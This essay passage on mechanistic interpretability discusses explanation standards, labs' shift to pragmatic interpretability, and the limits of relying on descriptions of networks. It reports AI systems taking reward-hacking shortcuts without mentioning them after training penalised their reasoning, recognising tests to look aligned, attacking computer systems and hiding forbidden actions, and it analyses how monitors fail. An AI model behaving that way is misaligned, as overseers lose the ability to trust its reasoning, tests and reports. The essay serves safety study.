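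The paper hypothesizes that deep networks have a "fractured" understanding, built from many pieces that each work locally rather than from a few general principles. If this is right, a compact description of a large network will often hold only over a narrow range, and won't show where that range ends.

### What a mechanistic explanation has to match

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets a stricter standard. An explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could fail. The paper compares believing a network only because of its track record to consulting an oracle.

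The paper also distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, a toy network that doubles a number by adding *x* and *x* is a behaviourally faithful explanation of one that adds 2*x* and 0, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

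For a large network, an account that matched every activation exactly would probably be about as long as the network. The paper therefore ties the required precision to the explanation's purpose, and quotes a saying known as Dmitry's Koan: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while monitoring or steering a model may require a much less precise one.

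Several explanations may meet these requirements at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss how to choose between them, starting from the rival accounts of the networks that rearrange five objects. They give more weight to success on data that arrived after the explanation than on data its inventor already had. They also want an explanation to be hard to vary. If *P* is the probability that it gives to the observed data and *k* is its complexity, every small change to it should lower

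log *P* − *k*.

Kepler's laws fail this test when the magnetic fibres are attached, because the fibres add complexity without improving the fit. A true mechanism would also fail if the only data were those the laws already fit. Newton's gravity, for example, would raise *k* without improving the fit to Mars. Gravity is worth the extra complexity only when the data include comets, moons and disturbed orbits. With a network, researchers can add activations and the results of interventions to the data, and a mechanism is worth its complexity if it predicts them.

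Ayonrinde and Jaburi review four methods and single out compact proofs as promising. This is the method used to derive the accuracy guarantees for the five-object networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field in general neglects simplicity and explanations that unify many observations.

Even a faithful explanation of a network may not explain the product that people use. A commercial AI system may call the network many times, give it tools, or combine it with other networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that explaining one network may do little to explain such a system, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

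### From full explanation to useful tools

Some of the largest teams in the field no longer have complete explanation as their main goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

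In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and judges its methods by measurable results on test tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

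One of his reasons is that developers may soon learn less by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, for example by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model did such a thing, and they can't wait for a complete theory of the model.

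Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its activations into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such translations on models in use, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. That seems right, because a translation can read well and still be wrong, and nobody has a list of the model's true thoughts to check it against.

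This attitude is a little like structural realism, because the team relies on relations that hold up in practice and leaves open what underlies them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic about mechanisms. It argues that more than a decade of research gives reason to doubt that detailed understanding will lead to control, and that the word "mechanistic" wrongly suggests that people can take a network apart and study it step by step, like clockwork.

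A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the opposite complaint, that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that researchers who ask in advance how their work will be useful will miss them. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what understanding mechanics would do for the world.

Newton is an example chosen for his success, since people rarely cite the curious people whose work led nowhere. He also had plenty of time, because Mars didn't change in the 78 years between *Astronomia nova* and the *Principia*, whereas a developer may replace a network within months.

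### How networks differ from planets

Researchers can inspect and alter a network far more freely than Kepler could inspect or alter a planet, and their measurements are exact. If a description of a network gives the wrong activation, the error is therefore in the description, whereas a discrepancy of two minutes of arc in a model of Mars might have come from Tycho's observation.

Only people who have the weights get this advantage. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet sees just its inputs and outputs, though unlike Kepler they can choose the inputs.

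Relying on a description of a network is also riskier because developers keep retraining their models, and a description of the old version may not fit the new one. For example, a safety team might find that difficult problems always leave a trace in a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how such a finding can go out of date without anyone intending it.

Networks also meet a much wider range of new cases than planets do. A planet stays near the same orbit, so next year's positions resemble last year's. A chatbot may receive a question in a rare language, a long document full of errors, or a request designed to get round its safeguards. Some people look for inputs that make a model misbehave so that they can exploit them, which has no equivalent for planets. An exception that would turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations may turn up quickly when thousands of people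 are looking.

A network may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, on the change of direction at Google DeepMind, begins with an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did well on Anthropic's tests for misalignment (behaviour that goes against what its developers intend), but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. So Anthropic's researchers weakened the activations associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

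They did this without knowing the circuit the model uses to recognise a test. They needed only a pattern of activations that correlated with this recognition, and an intervention to show that the pattern mattered. So an account can be useful if it goes beyond describing behaviour, even without a full mechanism. Still, the intervention may have left some of the recognition in place, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test at all.

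### How a training penalty broke a useful rule

Developers often rely on the rule that a model usually mentions its shortcuts in its written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The rule is convenient because searching the reasoning for signs of cheating is easier than checking every solution.

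*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run at Google that weakened this rule. Google meant to penalize shortcuts in the model's solutions but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The first two rows below set the starting level at 100.

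| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by shortcut-related words, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The number of signs per shortcut-related word roughly tripled (1.26/0.39 = 3.2).

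The shortcuts that the model didn't mention can't account for the whole fall in the number of words. If the signs in the first row track the actual number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 80 of those 126, compared with about 89 of the original 100, so mentions fell by only 10%. The model must also have used fewer such words when it did mention a shortcut, or used them less in solutions that contained none.

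Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning was probably the cause. Both runs were small and neither involved a released model, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run.

The rule had held because the model tended to write about a shortcut while working it out. Training then penalised such writing, and the model could avoid some of the penalty by using the shortcut without mentioning it. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Nothing similar happens with planets, because using Kepler's laws doesn't change their orbits.

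People could predict this failure without knowing any of the network's circuits, as long as they knew that the penalty depended on the reasoning and that training tends to reduce whatever it penalises. Google also found the silent shortcuts without knowing a mechanism, by checking the solutions. The rule's users needed a rough idea of why it held and what could make it fail, much as Kepler needed some idea of what could affect a planet's period before he could extend his third law to a new planet.

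Anthropic has several times accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, according to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post warns that observers might see a model do something bad and wrongly conclude that it was an accident because its reasoning looked innocent. If developers then use that model's reasoning to start training the next one, the next model could inherit the habit. The post adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on written reasoning when it argued that its models were low-risk, which limits how much the mistakes weaken that argument.

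### Which uses need more than a description

A description is enough for forecasting under familiar conditions. A company that has trained models of ten sizes by one method can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a somewhat larger one without knowing which of the three theories of scaling is right.

The best objection is that nobody can be sure which conditions are familiar. Anyone who had watched Marcus's network handle even numbers would probably have thought the odd numbers between them were familiar enough. A mechanism would help because it would show what the network's success depends on. But a company can also check its forecast. If the model's loss is higher than forecast, the company will find out during training and lose some money. A description without a mechanism is a reasonable basis for decisions when its failures are easy to see and the damage is survivable.

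Steering a model takes a bit more than describing its ordinary behaviour, because the description doesn't cover what happens after an intervention, so developers have to test the intervention itself. They may not need to know why it works, since edits to a model's stored facts succeeded even after their explanation had lost its main support. But an intervention may have effects that nobody tested for. Unlearning methods, for example, often hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Further tests can catch some of these effects, but they only cover what somebody thought to check.

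For monitoring, developers need to know what links the warning sign to the behaviour and whether training is weakening that link. The Google case shows why a good record isn't enough. A defender of imperfect monitors could reply that developers can combine several. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and their misses are independent, one bad action in a thousand gets past all three.

That reply is fair, but it depends entirely on the three failing independently. If one round of training hides the same actions from all three, as many as one in ten could get through. Monitors that read activations might fail in different circumstances from monitors that read text, which is a good reason to have both. But training a model against an activation monitor could spoil the monitor, just as Google's penalty spoiled the written reasoning.

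Ruling out rare harmful behaviour is much harder. Suppose a model passes *n* tests without a single failure, and the tests are a random sample of its real use. The true failure rate is then below about

3/*n*,

with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, up to 0.03% of uses could still go wrong. For a model with 100 million uses a day, that is 30,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, developers would need three billion clean tests.

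It gets worse if the model can recognise tests. Let *d* be the share of tests that it recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Only the others count as evidence, so the limit on its failure rate elsewhere becomes

3/[*n*(1 − *d*)].

With *d* = 0.9, the same 10,000 tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate.

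In principle, knowing the mechanism could solve this problem. If researchers knew everything in a network that could lead to a harmful output, and when it would act, they wouldn't have to wait for the output to appear in a test. But they would need an account of the whole network. A partial account can reveal one harmful mechanism, which is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that the rest of the network is safe. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

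A proposed mechanism can also be wrong. Researchers found tens of thousands of explanations that fitted one tiny network, so an explanation of a large one could pass every available test and still give false reassurance. The guarantees from the compact proofs hold even if the explanation is false, but so far the proofs work only on very small networks.

The strongest objection to requiring a mechanism is therefore that nobody can meet the requirement. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain, and drug trials are too small to rule out rare side effects. Regulators approve drugs anyway and watch for problems afterwards.

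This is sensible when the first few failures are tolerable and somebody will notice them, but not when a single failure could be a catastrophe or the model hides its failures. In those cases developers can still limit what the model can do. If a model has no way to send anything to a power station's computers, its owners can know it won't shut the station down without understanding its circuits. They do need to be sure that there is no connection, and they give up whatever useful work the model could have done with one.
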